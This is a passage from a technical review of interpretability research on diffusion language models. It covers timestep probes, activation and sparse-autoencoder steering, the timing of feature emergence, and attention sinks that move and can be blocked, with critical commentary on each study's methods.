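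Hidden states evidently contain information that those statistics don't capture. But the paired answers came from different questions, so some of this information could again reflect question difficulty. Following several steps also adds little compared with the gain from reading hidden states at all.

### The implicit timestep

Even without the noise level as an input, LLaDA and Dream could work out how far denoising has advanced. As *DiffusionBERT* (2022) already noted, a network can infer the timestep by counting mask tokens. The natural quantity to probe for is the visible share of the answer,

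$$u = 1 - \frac{\text{number of masked positions}}{L}$$

where $L$ is the length of the answer. Since $u$ is a number and not a yes-or-no label, researchers score these probes with $R^2$. It equals 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe no better than always guessing the average.

Rulli and colleagues trained probes to predict the visible share $u$ from the hidden state at a single position in Dream and LLaDA-1.5, a later version of LLaDA. Small neural networks achieved an $R^2$ above 0.5 at every layer of LLaDA-1.5, with similar results in Dream. These networks worked at both masked and visible positions. Linear probes did well in the early and middle layers, but their $R^2$ fell to about zero in the last ones. The last layers therefore still encode $u$, but in a form that a linear probe can't recover.

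A successful probe alone is weak evidence of what a network has learned to compute. *Mean Mode Screaming* (2026) found that even an untrained image-generating network made the timestep partly readable, because the noisy input already contains it. In a masked DLM, any network that mixes information across positions might also make the timestep partly readable.

In *Induction in Both Directions*, Catruna and Radoi (2026) trained small masked DLMs with only attention layers, mainly to study how such models copy repeated text. They also traced where information about the share of masked tokens first appears. A linear probe could not predict this share from the embedding at a single position ($R^2$ of about 0), because that embedding contains no information about the other tokens. After the first attention layer, $R^2$ was between 0.82 and 0.91 in all six models.

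It is easy to see how one layer could be enough. If an attention head gives every position equal weight, and adds 1 in some direction for each mask and 0 for each other token, its output in that direction is

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}[x_i = \mathrm{M}]$$

which is the masked share. (Catruna and Radoi did not show that their models use exactly this head.)

They then tested whether the models use the information about the masked share. When they kept the words around a masked position fixed but masked more words far away, the entropy of the prediction rose by 0.29 to 0.45 nats. Losing useful distant words could explain this rise, so they also ran a test that masked no additional words. They took the hidden state's component along the masked-share direction from a heavily masked run and inserted it at the same position in a lightly masked one. Entropy rose in all six models, by 13%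 to 88% of the entropy difference between the two runs and by about 40% on average. A change of equal size in a random direction had little effect.

This is consistent with the principle that the correct probabilities depend only on the visible tokens. The share of masked tokens is a property of the sequence itself, and a network can use it as a rough guide to how uncertain its predictions should be. The inserted component gives the network a false value for that share.

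### Steering the timestep in large models

Rulli and colleagues tried a similar intervention in the large models. They sorted hidden states into 100 bins by visible share and averaged each bin to get a mean vector $\mu_u$ for each layer. To steer from a visible share of $u$ to one of $u'$, they replaced one mean with the other at every position:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \mu_u + \mu_{u'}$$

In late layers, steering towards a later stage made predictions more confident and lowered their entropy, and steering towards an earlier stage did the opposite. Random changes of the same size produced no consistent trend and altered the predicted probabilities about half as much.

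The 100 mean vectors vary mostly along one or two directions and form a curve like a parabola. When Rulli and colleagues steered using only the top two directions, the effects were almost the same as with the full vectors. Changes outside those two directions, scaled up to the same size, had no coherent effect.

There is a complication, because the averages include both masked and visible positions. If these two groups have averages $\mu^{\text{masked}}$ and $\mu^{\text{visible}}$, then

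$$\mu_u = (1-u)\,\mu^{\text{masked}} + u\,\mu^{\text{visible}}$$

Even if the averages for masked and visible positions both stayed fixed during denoising, $\mu_u$ would move along a straight line as masks disappeared. The curvature means that something else changes too. Still, part of the steering effect could come from making masked positions resemble visible ones, where the network's predictions are normally confident. Averaging over only the masked positions would remove this problem. Catruna and Radoi's test avoids it because the position they altered was masked in both runs.

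Besides changing confidence, steering lowered Dream's accuracy on GSM8K from 68.8% to 23.1% when the target was a finished text, largely because the model produced end-of-text tokens too early. The direction that encodes progress in Dream therefore also seems to influence which tokens the model predicts. LLaDA's accuracy stayed within about three points of its usual 84.3% for all the targets tried.

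When Rulli and colleagues steered LLaDA at layer 6, the share of masked tokens their probes recovered mostly returned to normal in later layers. Those layers can recompute this share from the sequence, which is still represented in the hidden states at every position. Extreme steering targets were harder to correct, especially in the first denoising steps.

### Readable layers and steerable layers

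A direction that predicts a property well can still be a poor way to change it. Miglani and colleagues added their correctness direction to DiffuCoder's hidden states during generation to try to improve its programs. Without steering, 43.3% of programs passed their tests. Steering towards "pass" lowered this to 38.8% and steering towards "fail" to 29.8%, while random directions of equal size gave 42.9% on average.

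They suggest that a single direction for "correct" is too coarse to repair a program, since one program may need a different loop condition and another a different algorithm. Breaking working code is also much easier than fixing broken code, which would explain why only the push towards "fail" had a large effect.

A correctness signal can be useful even if it is not a steering direction. Zhao and colleagues used theirs to decide which math answers to rework. When the signal indicated a high risk of error, their system masked part of the draft again, generated eight alternatives and chose among them with a second classifier. Accuracy rose by 2.2 to 5.4 percentage points, with 1.8 to 2.6 times the usual amount of denoising. The model still had to generate the correction, and the hidden states only indicated which answers to rework and which alternative to keep.

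Even for a broad property such as sentiment, the layers where probes are most accurate may not be the best ones to steer. Zhou and colleagues probed MDLM for the sentiment of film reviews, as they did with Dream, with half the tokens masked. Accuracy rose with depth across the 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11, and levelled off at about 84% to 85% in layers 8 to 11. They then used features from sparse autoencoders to steer sentiment in groups of three layers, and measured the swing, which is the difference in the share of positive texts between the strongest push towards positive sentiment and the strongest push towards negative.

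| Layers steered | Average probe accuracy | Swing (percentage points) | Perplexity of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–7 | 83.3% | 74.2 | 42–51 |
| 7–9 | 84.4% | 70.3 | 40–49 |
| 8–10 | 84.4% | 62.1 | 40–46 |
| 9–11 | 84.3% | 59.8 | 40–43 |

Steering had less effect at later layers, even though the probes worked slightly better there. Zhou and colleagues explain that a change made at an earlier layer passes through more layers, which can amplify it. In LLaDA, though, later layers mostly undid early changes to the timestep, so passing through more layers does not always amplify a change. The effect may depend on whether later layers can recompute the property from the rest of the sequence.

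The gap in MDLM also comes mostly from steering, since average probe accuracy differs by only about one point between the groups. Perplexity (last column), which measures how unlikely the text is under another language model, varied most when the early layers were steered. The same nominal steering strength may have disturbed the model more in those layers, so a fairer test would compare the groups at equal perplexity.

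The pattern does not hold for DLMs in general either. In SEDD, steering layers 8 to 10 gave a swing of 90.8 points, compared with 38.8 for layers 5 to 7. Zhou and colleagues attribute SEDD's difference from MDLM to the training loss, since the two models differ in little else. They see hints of MDLM's pattern in LLaDA, which has a similar loss, because the features that best separate the two kinds of review are at layer 14, while steering works best at layer 26. But LLaDA's probes reach 98.0% accuracy at layer 26, almost their peak, so by that measure the easiest layer to steer is also among the most readable.

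## Features found by sparse autoencoders and when they appear

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a set of directions, called features, from a model's hidden states. Unlike a linear probe, it doesn't need researchers to label a property in advance. They work out what each feature responds to after training. Because a DLM recomputes its hidden states at every denoising step, researchers can also track the step at which a feature becomes active.

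Most of the evidence on DLMs comes from two 2026 studies. *DLM-Scope*, an ICML paper, covers Dream and LLaDA. In the other, Zhou and colleagues trained SAEs on those two models and on MDLM and SEDD.

### The Top-K sparse autoencoder

Both studies use the Top-K design. It turns a hidden state $h$ into a list of feature activations $z$, then uses $z$ to rebuild an approximation $\hat{h}$:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

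The matrices $W$ and offsets $b$ are learned. TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, so $\hat{h}$ is a fixed offset plus a weighted sum of at most $k$ directions. In MDLM, Zhou and colleagues represent a hidden state of 768 numbers with 32 active features out of 12,288. In LLaDA, they use 32 out of 16,384.

Training minimizes the squared distance between $h$ and $\hat{h}$. This objective doesn't require features to be meaningful, but researchers hope that each will represent something recognizable because only a few can be active at once. To see how a feature affects the output, they can multiply its direction by the unembedding. For example, one MDLM feature mainly promotes "midfield", "winger" and "Championship".

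### Training on partly masked text

A token position's hidden state can be very different when 10% of the text is masked than when 90% is. An SAE trained at one masking rate might therefore fail at others, so Zhou and colleagues sampled rates uniformly. They then checked whether MDLM's features separated kinds of text equally well at five noise levels. They summarize the variation as less than 15%, but in their detailed results only 20% to 60% of the features they checked varied that little, depending on the layer and the attribute. One sentiment feature barely separated positive from negative reviews in nearly complete text but separated them much better in heavily masked text.

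*DLM-Scope* also trains one set of SAEs only on masked positions and another only on visible ones. For each model, it trains 36 SAEs, covering six layers and six values of $k$, on 150 million tokens each.

*Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) describes other ways that earlier work on diffusion models handled the denoising steps: training a separate SAE for each step, reusing one from a single step, or giving a shared SAE the step as an input. Separate SAEs can specialize, but researchers then have to match features at one step to those at the next.

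### How well the features reconstruct and explain

A common measure of reconstruction is explained variance,

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\sum \|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\sum \|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average hidden state. It equals 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for an SAE that always returns the average. In both Dream and LLaDA, explained variance rose as $k$ grew. Early and middle layers needed only a moderate number of active features, while deep layers needed more.

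To interpret the features, DLM-Scope gave GPT-4o-mini passages that strongly activated a feature and asked for a one-sentence explanation. GPT-4o-mini then used that explanation to predict which of a new set of passages would activate the feature. Its predictions were all correct for a feature that responds to the letters "ht", and 13 of 14 were correct for one about the Internet of Things. For a feature described as responding to the letter "e", it predicted that all 14 passages would activate the feature, but only four did.

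These accuracies are hard to interpret without a baseline. For example, the explanation for a feature that responds to single-letter variables in mathematical formulas scored 71%. Only four of its 14 passages activated the feature, so predicting that none would activate it also scores 71%.

At five of the six layers tested, features learned from the base version of Dream worked about as well in the instruction-tuned version as features learned from that version itself. They did much worse at layer 27, close to the output, so instruction tuning seems to change the last layers most.

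### Why an imperfect copy can lower the loss

A stricter test replaces $h$ with $\hat{h}$ at one layer, runs the rest of the network, and measures how the loss changes. In AR models the loss usually rises, as expected, because the SAE discards part of the hidden state. *DLM-Scope* found that in Dream and LLaDA, inserting the SAE at an early layer could lower the loss on masked tokens, an effect that was absent or much weaker in the AR models.

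Early layers of a DLM may contain less information for an SAE to lose, because masked positions still have similar representations several layers into the network, whereas every position in an AR model starts from an actual word. This could explain why inserting the SAE would raise loss only slightly, but not why it would lower loss. Perhaps the SAE removes variation that interferes with later layers' computation.

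Inserting the SAE could also lower the loss by making the model less overconfident, without making its top predictions more accurate. For example, a model that always chooses between two tokens, gives its top token a probability of 99%, and is right 80% of the time has an average loss of 0.93. Lowering that probability to 80% without changing the top token would reduce the loss to 0.50. Measuring how often the top prediction is correct, with and without the SAE, would help separate these explanations.

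### Steering and decoding order in DLM-Scope

DLM-Scope steered models with a feature by adding its direction to the hidden states at every denoising step. The models continued neutral openings such as "Once upon a time," for 30 tokens, and each feature's score combined the increase in the target concept with the change in the text's perplexity. Features in Dream and LLaDA often scored higher than features in the autoregressive models Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.

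The comparison doesn't show that DLM features are better. Steering acts on a DLM at every denoising step, and at every position if the researcher chooses, so the same nominal strength is a different intervention in a DLM than in an AR model. The effect also depends on the number of steps. In one example, steering with a feature for upper and lower bounds made Dream repeat words about limits when it had 10 steps, but with 50 steps the text mentioned a limit only briefly. The AR results are uncertain too, because *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that labelling features differently made SAE steering in AR models much more effective than an earlier benchmark had found.

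The team also used features to compare the orders in which Dream can reveal tokens. At each position, they took the set of most active features at two consecutive steps and divided the number of features in both sets by the number in at least one. For example, two sets of 32 that share 24 features score 24/40, or 0.6.

Dream was tested on 800 GSM8K problems, revealing one token per step. It solved 56% and 59% of them with two orders that revealed tokens based on confidence, and 8% with an order that ignored confidence. Under the confidence-based orders, features at masked positions changed more at first and then settled quickly. Features in deep layers kept changing after a position's token was fixed, presumably because attention brought in information from newly revealed tokens. Under the order that ignored confidence, features changed less throughout.

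The team suggests that these patterns could help design better orders. With only three orders, two of them similar, it is hard to tell whether the feature changes contribute to good answers or just accompany them. A run that gets 92% of its problems wrong also produces different text, which would change the features by itself.

### Choosing features by contrast

Zhou and colleagues started from three attributes and looked for the features that track them. For topic, they compared 5,000 sports articles with 5,000 business articles. For sentiment, they compared positive and negative film reviews, and for style, formal and informal writing. They masked 30%, 50% or 70% of each text and ranked features by Cohen's $d$, a standard effect size:

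$$d_j = \frac{\bar{z}_j^{+} - \bar{z}_j^{-}}{\sqrt{\big(\mathrm{Var}(z_j^{+}) + \mathrm{Var}(z_j^{-})\big)/2}}$$

Here $\bar{z}_j^{+}$ and $\bar{z}_j^{-}$ are feature $j$'s average activations in the two groups. (For this step they kept all positive activations, because a feature just outside the top 32 would otherwise look inactive.)

In MDLM's layer 7, the strongest sports feature has a $d$ of 0.60 and the strongest positive-sentiment feature has a $d$ of 0.17. If activations were normally distributed, a random token from a sports article would activate the sports feature more strongly than a random token from a business article 66% of the time. The equivalent figure for the sentiment feature would be 55%. A single feature is therefore weak evidence of a text's topic and even weaker evidence of its sentiment, though many features together can be informative.

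Features found by contrasting two collections of text can also reflect whatever else differs between them. In MDLM, a feature that promotes "Securities", "industry" and "regulatory" counts as both a business feature and a formal one. The strongest negative-sentiment feature mostly promotes runs of exclamation and question marks. When Zhou and colleagues steered LLaDA with formality features learned from news and reader comments, it repeated "president of the Senate" over and over. They switched to film reviews but found only 263 informal ones, so the style features for LLaDA and Dream come from a small sample.

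They also conclude that the training loss shapes the features, because MDLM's features match Dream's better than they match SEDD's, with an average best-match cosine similarity of 0.23 for Dream and 0.08 for SEDD. But they compared MDLM with Dream by which words the features promote, and with SEDD by the directions themselves. Two separately trained networks needn't use the same direction for the same concept. The best of 50 random directions in 768 dimensions would also score about 0.08, so the SEDD score is little help in judging whether MDLM and SEDD learned similar features.

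### When topic, sentiment and style form

To measure timing, Zhou and colleagues generated 5,000 texts per model and recorded the top 20 features for each attribute at every step. They divided the run into equal blocks and calculated each block's share of emergence, meaning its share of the total growth in activation:

$$f_b = \frac{\max(0,\; \bar{z}_{\text{end of } b} - \bar{z}_{\text{start of } b})}{\sum_{b'} \max(0,\; \bar{z}_{\text{end of } b'} - \bar{z}_{\text{start of } b'})}$$

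If a feature's average activation starts at 0 and is 7, 8, 6 and 10 after four successive blocks, the increases are 7, 1, 0 and 4, and the blocks' shares of the total increase are 58%, 8%, 0% and 33%. The formula counts the drop in the third block as zero, so it can't show an attribute that forms and then fades.

The table shows results for each model at the deepest layer with an SAE. The lengths come from the steering experiments, which used the same numbers of steps.

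| Model | Positions | Steps | When the features grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 1,024 | 1,024 | Topic: 71% in the first eighth of the run |
| SEDD | 1,024 | 1,024 | Topic: 75% in the first eighth |
| LLaDA | 64 | 64 | Sentiment: about 72% in the first eighth; topic and style: 27–35% |
| Dream | 64 | 256 | All three attributes: only in the last quarter |

In MDLM, topic features reached half of their total growth at step 22 (2% of the run), and sentiment features did so at step 232 (23%). MDLM reveals about one token per step in this setting, so only about 22 of 1,024 tokens were visible by step 22. Topic and style features grew more gradually in LLaDA, and its earlier layers showed less concentration than its deepest layer.

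Some of this growth could simply be a response to visible words, which increase in number during the run, so Zhou and colleagues compared activation at masked and visible positions. Early in MDLM's runs, topic features were more active at masked positions, which suggests that the network was already predicting sports words there. Sentiment features at layer 5 were at first far more active at visible positions, so they may have been responding to the words already there. At layer 7, sentiment features were at first more active at masked positions, like the topic features.

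The measured timing also depends on the texts included in the analysis. Zhou and colleagues kept only texts that a classifier confidently assigned to the target attribute, which were 7% to 18% of the texts for topic and 22% to 64% for sentiment. This would exclude a text that looked like sports at step 22 but ended up about politics. The 2% figure therefore describes when texts that end up about sports start to look like sports texts. Li and colleagues' figures for early answer convergence have the same limitation.

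The comparison between attributes is also uncertain because the sentiment features come from film reviews, while MDLM generates general web text without a prompt. Features tied to reviewing vocabulary might respond late, or weakly, to sentiment expressed in other ways.

### Dream's late emergence

Zhou and colleagues say that Dream's lateness is "likely" due to its AR initialization, which they think makes it finalize tokens late in the run. They did not test this, and it is not obvious why AR initialization would have this effect, since an AR model finalizes one token per pass from the first pass onwards.

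The settings in the table suggest a simpler explanation. Dream had 256 steps to fill 64 positions, or a quarter of a token per step. If the sampler rounds the number of tokens due at each step down to a whole number, it reveals nothing until 64 steps remain, which is the last quarter of the run. Until then, every pass would receive the same masked sequence and compute the same hidden states, so the features could not grow.

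This would explain why the first six of eight blocks contributed exactly zero at every layer. It also fits the results from DLM-Scope, where Dream revealed one token per step and its features changed early under the confidence-based orders. Running Dream with 64 steps for 64 tokens would settle the question and take little compute.

### A schedule for steering

Most steering methods push equally hard at every step. Zhou and colleagues instead scale the push by how much an attribute usually grows in that block. If $\alpha$ is the overall strength, the strength at a step in block $b$ is

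$$\alpha_b = \alpha\,\frac{f_b}{\max_{b'} f_{b'}}$$

The block with the most growth is pushed at full strength, and the others are pushed in proportion to their growth. For topic in MDLM, the first block has 71% of the growth and the other seven average about 4% each, so those seven are pushed at about 6% of full strength on average.

Only tokens carry over between denoising steps, so steering at a given step can affect the text only through the tokens the sampler reveals at that step. Steering MDLM strongly in the first eighth of the run changes about an eighth of the words. The model then fills in the rest from that context with little interference, which should make the text more natural.

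Zhou and colleagues back the schedule with a theorem about an idealized case. Let a push of strength $\alpha_t$ at step $t$ shift the attribute by $s_t\alpha_t$ and do damage $\tfrac{1}{2}c_t\alpha_t^2$, where damage is how far the model's predictions move from their unsteered values. Doubling the push then doubles its effect but quadruples its damage. The best strategy makes $\alpha_t$ proportional to $s_t/c_t$, and for the same total damage it shifts the attribute $\rho$ times as far as equal steering, where

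$$\rho^2 = \frac{\big(\sum_t s_t^2/c_t\big)\big(\sum_t c_t\big)}{\big(\sum_t s_t\big)^2}$$

Suppose there are four steps, each with a damage weight of 1, and only the first affects the attribute, with $s_1 = 4$. A push of 1 at every step shifts the attribute by 4, while a push of 2 at the first step alone shifts it by 8 and does the same damage, 2. If all four steps were equally effective, it would be best to steer equally at each one.

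The theorem does not directly cover SAE features. The schedule relies on the assumption that steering works best at the steps where features grow most, which Zhou and colleagues call plausible but unproven. The formulas also hold only for small interventions, while the experiments used steering strengths of up to 20.

### Gains over equal steering

The next table averages each method's results over the three attributes, using the strength that gave the method its highest confidence within limits on text quality. Confidence is the average probability that a classifier assigns to the target attribute. Fluency is a language model's rating from 1 to 5.

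| Model | Confidence, equal | Confidence, scheduled | Fluency, unsteered | Fluency, equal | Fluency, scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 89.5% | 89.1% | 2.32 | 2.06 | 2.15 |
| SEDD | 97.7% | 89.1% | 2.23 | 2.00 | 2.17 |
| LLaDA | 95.0% | 84.8% | 3.56 | 2.56 | 2.97 |
| Dream | 99.5% | 98.8% | 3.75 | 2.05 | 2.21 |

The evidence that the schedule is more efficient is clearest for MDLM. Confidence was almost the same under both methods, but perplexity was 59.7 with the schedule and 86.3 with equal steering. Unsteered text had a perplexity of 46.0. In SEDD and LLaDA, the schedule also gave better text but steered less strongly, so those results alone don't show that it is more efficient.

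Comparisons at equal confidence are fairer, and in these the schedule gave better quality 82.2% of the time. It also beat a simpler method in 71.5% of comparisons. That method steers at constant strength within the main window of growth and not at all outside it. Limiting steering to the right times therefore seems to help, and varying its strength seems to help further. At equal quality, however, the schedule gave higher confidence than equal steering in only 46.7% of comparisons. Ties may partly explain this, since both methods often reach nearly 100% confidence.

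A classifier can also be highly confident about useless text. When Zhou and colleagues steered Dream towards sports, the classifier was 100% confident with both equal steering and the schedule, but fluency, where 1 means incoherent gibberish, was only 1.01 and 1.19 respectively. Steering Dream without an SAE, by adding the average difference between the two groups' hidden states, gave 95.5% confidence across the three attributes and a fluency of 2.96.

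The theorem predicts that attributes with more concentrated growth should gain more from the schedule. Zhou and colleagues measure concentration over $K = 8$ blocks as

$$\eta = K\sum_b f_b^2$$

which is 1 for even growth and 8 if it all falls in one block. If every step had the same cost and feature growth matched $s_t$ exactly, $\eta$ would equal $\rho^2$. Within MDLM, SEDD and LLaDA, the three attributes ranked by $\eta$ were in the same order as their gains in quality.

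This agreement is weaker than it sounds. It uses perplexity for MDLM and SEDD but fluency for LLaDA, because repetitive text from LLaDA can get a misleadingly good perplexity. If fluency is used for every model, only LLaDA's ranking is perfect. LLaDA's $\eta$ for sentiment is also reported as 1.68, but a block with 72% of the growth would make it at least 4.1, so the reported value presumably comes from a different layer. With the deepest layer, LLaDA's ranking would probably no longer be perfect, since sentiment gained least from the schedule.

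The schedule's most practical advantage may be that it needs less tuning. In each model, Zhou and colleagues tried one steering strength for seven combinations of attributes. Using it instead of the best strength for each combination lowered average confidence by 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points with the schedule and by 1.4 to 9.2 points with equal steering.

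## How attention shifts between denoising steps

Self-attention is the only part of the network that moves information between positions, so researchers have studied attention weights to see what changes as a DLM fills in its text. The most visible pattern is the attention sink, a token that receives a large share of the attention from other tokens but carries little meaning. AR models usually have a sink at the start of the text. DLMs also have sinks, but many of them move during denoising.

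### Why autoregressive models have sinks

Each layer's self-attention consists of several heads, which compute their weights separately. In one head, position $i$ gives position $j$ the weight $A_{ij}$ and receives the mixture $o_i$:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,v_j$$

The query $q$, key $k$ and value $v$ are vectors that the head computes from the hidden states, and $d$ is the number of coordinates in a query or key. The weights from each position add up to 1, so a head must assign attention to some positions even when it has nothing useful to add. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) gave this explanation in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, which introduced the term "attention sink". In an AR model, the first tokens are suited to being sinks because every later position can attend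 to them.

AR models also depend on these tokens. When Llama-2-13B could attend to only the latest 1,024 tokens of a book, its perplexity was 5,158. With the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, it was 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position matters far more than their meaning.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, 2025) argue that attention sinks keep a deep network from mixing information between tokens so much that they become hard to tell apart. In a typical prompt to Llama 405B, almost 80% of the attention goes to the start token. One head in Gemma 7B attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start token. The start token has the shortest value vector, so attending to it leaves the hidden state almost unchanged.

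That head also shows why an attention map can't establish influence. Position $j$ contributes $A_{ij}v_j$, so a weight of 0.8 on a value vector of length 0.5 contributes less than a weight of 0.2 on one of length 10. Later layers may also not use what the head adds, or may cancel it. Researchers have to remove a sink to find out whether it affects the output.

In a toy task from *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026), a small model learned to send 99% of its attention to a sink whenever attention should add nothing. Setting the sink's value vector to zero left the error at 0.019, while blocking attention to the sink gave an error of 0.144, and giving the sink an ordinary token's value vector gave 0.500. The model therefore needed somewhere to send its attention that would add almost nothing to the output. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*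 (2026) describes a rival view, in which a sink temporarily holds information that the model retrieves later.

### Sinks that move

Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models*, studied LLaDA, Dream and MMaDA, a model built from LLaDA that also handles images. For each head and step, they average the attention that token $j$ receives from all $S$ positions. If $\bar{A}_j$ is this average, the token is a sink when

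$$\bar{A}_j > \frac{1}{S-1}\sum_{k \neq j}\bar{A}_k + \epsilon$$

with $\epsilon = 3$. No token could meet this condition as written, because an average of weights can't exceed 1. They presumably used the total attention each token receives. Every position gives out a total of 1, so the average token also receives 1, and a sink would need about four times that. In a sequence of 64 tokens, the threshold ruled out at least 96% of them.

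In LLaDA, an attention sink often stays in one place for several steps and then disappears, though one lasted only a single step. Deeper layers have fewer sinks, usually one or two. In some heads of the deepest layers, masked positions attend to one sink and visible positions to another. Dream's sinks often start at the rightmost mask and move left as tokens appear, mostly in early layers. MMaDA has the fewest sinks, and they mostly stay in place.

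Newlines made up 37% of the sinks in LLaDA, 9% in Dream and 18% in MMaDA. Mask tokens made up 37%, 32% and 17%. Rulli and colleagues conclude that sinks depend on the kind of token in LLaDA and mainly on position in Dream. The newline figures fit this conclusion, since newlines are rare in most text. The mask figures are weaker evidence because, on average over a run, about half of the 128 answer positions were masked, so with a 64-token prompt, masks would make up a third of all tokens anyway.

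LLaDA's sinks also tend to move right as the sampler finishes each block, so some of this movement may come from the block order. Running LLaDA without blocks would test that.

Myrzakhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models*, measured the movement by combining all heads and layers. At each step $t$, they calculated the average position of the sinks, weighted by the attention $m_t(i)$ that each one receives:

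$$c_t = \frac{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{S}_t} m_t(i)\,i}{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{S}_t} m_t(i)}$$

Here $\mathcal{S}_t$ is the set of sinks. The variance of $c_t$ over a run was orders of magnitude larger in LLaDA and Dream than in Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, where it was close to zero. But this average can change even if no sink moves. With two equally strong sinks at positions 0 and 100, $c_t$ is 50, and if the second one disappears, $c_t$ drops to 0. The average drifted to the right in both DLMs, while Rulli and colleagues saw Dream's sinks move left. The direction therefore seems to depend on which heads and layers are included.

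Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fully Random Masking*, averaged attention over the heads in Dream's last layer and found that each token attends to largely the same tokens throughout denoising. This is compatible with the moving sinks, because they are most prominent in Dream's early layers and averaging over heads may hide them.

### Blocking the sinks

Rulli and colleagues tested whether DLMs depend on their attention sinks by finding the strongest sinks in each head at one denoising step and blocking all attention to those tokens at the next. They ran the same test on Llama-3.1-8B, choosing the sinks from the last token's attention.

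| Task | Sinks blocked | LLaDA | Dream | MMaDA | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 76% | 82% | 54% | 85% |
| GSM8K | 1 | 75% | 79% | 53% | 2% |
| GSM8K | 5 | 73% | 78% | 54% | 2% |
| GSM8K | 10 | 55% | 75% | 37% | 1% |
| HumanEval | None | 37% | 60% | 16% | 66% |
| HumanEval | 1 | 37% | 64% | 16% | 0% |
| HumanEval | 5 | 39% | 61% | 18% | 0% |
| HumanEval | 10 | 35% | 57% | 9% | 0% |

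Llama fails completely without its main sink, while the DLMs barely suffer. (The paper puts the cost of blocking one sink at less than 1% in every DLM, but Dream lost 3 points on GSM8K.)

The contrast is very large, but the test is harder on Llama in one respect. Llama's sink stays in the same place, so blocking the previous step's sink always blocks the current one. In a DLM, the sink may have already moved, in which case the test blocks a token that is no longer a sink. Most sinks last for several steps, so this probably explains only part of the difference. Finding and blocking the sinks within the same step would remove the problem.

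The drop after blocking ten tokens is also hard to interpret. LLaDA's deeper layers have only one or two sinks each, so the ten must include ordinary tokens, and the model's 21-point loss on GSM8K could come from losing the content of those tokens. Blocking ten random tokens would have been a useful control.

Rulli and colleagues suggest two reasons why DLMs tolerate the loss of attention sinks, but they tested neither. Bidirectional attention gives information other routes through the sequence, and the sampler can postpone any prediction that becomes less confident when its sink disappears. Repeating the experiment with random remasking would show how much postponing predictions matters.

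### Adding a fixed sink

Even if DLMs can do without any particular sink, they may still need somewhere to send unused attention. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, compared the value vectors of 10,000 sinks with those of 10,000 other tokens. The average length was 2.36 for sinks and 7.60 for other tokens in LLaDA, and 3.15 and 7.79 in Dream. If a head in LLaDA puts 80% of its attention on a sink of average length and the rest on ordinary tokens, its output has a length of at most

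$$0.8 \times 2.36 + 0.2 \times 7.60 \approx 3.4$$

compared with up to 7.6 without the sink. So the sink can weaken the head's output considerably, but it doesn't silence it. (The very large activation in LLaDA is present at every position, so it can't by itself determine which token becomes a sink.)

Zhang and colleagues then trained small DLMs with one extra token. Every position can attend to this token, but it attends only to itself, so it can absorb attention without collecting any information from the text. For comparison, they tried gated attention, which lets the network scale down a head's output directly. The table gives average scores over eight benchmarks.

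| Model | Standard | Extra sink token | Gated attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, from Qwen2.5 | 40.6 | 45.8 | 42.9 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, from Qwen2.5 | 53.9 | 55.4 | 47.2 |
| 0.5 billion parameters, from scratch | 34.4 | 39.9 | 37.7 |

The extra token worked about equally well at the start or end of the sequence, and adding two or four instead of one gave no further benefit. It also worked when its value vector was set to zero in every layer, so it evidently helps without supplying any information. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, the 0.5-billion-parameter model initialized from Qwen2.5 scored 48.8 with the zero vector, 48.9 with the ordinary sink token and 35.2 with neither.

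Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains to stability, because the sink no longer moves. But their token also gives each head an empty place for its attention, which could help even if that place changed from step to step. Training with an empty token that moves between steps would distinguish between these explanations. The gain was much smaller in the larger model, and they tested no model near the size of LLaDA.

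These results are compatible with the blocking experiment. When one sink disappears, a DLM may use another token in its place, so losing any single sink does little harm even if the model needs at least one.

The pruning experiment by Myrzakhan and colleagues provides less evidence. They argue that moving sinks are dispensable, so the choice of which weights to delete should depend less on what the network computes at those positions. With half of LLaDA's weights deleted, this change raised the average score over eight benchmarks from 52.7 to 53.2 with one standard pruning method and left it almost unchanged, at 52.3 and 52.4, with another.

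Their formulas don't quite match the argument either. The formulas scale down each position by its average sink score over the denoising steps, so they discount tokens that are always sinks the most and tokens that are briefly sinks hardly at all. They also didn't apply the change to an AR model, so the small gains don't show that sinks matter less in DLMs.

### Attention floating

Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026) call the same movement "attention floating" in *Revealing the Attention Floating Mechanism in Masked Diffusion Models*. In one example, the most attended position in the first layer moved from about 17 to 34 and then to 46 as denoising progressed. They also found that the most attended tokens in LLaDA and Dream absorb a smaller share of attention than the start token does in Llama and Qwen.

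Dai and colleagues found that newlines made up 61% of floating tokens and masks only 2%, a far smaller share of masks than Rulli and colleagues found. The two studies used different texts, and Dai and colleagues averaged over attention heads before looking for sinks, so they would miss a mask that is a sink in only a few heads.

They describe a division of labour in which shallow layers track structure, such as line breaks and punctuation, and deep layers track content. To support it, they split each attention score into length and direction:

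$$q \cdot k = \|q\|\,\|k\|\cos\theta$$

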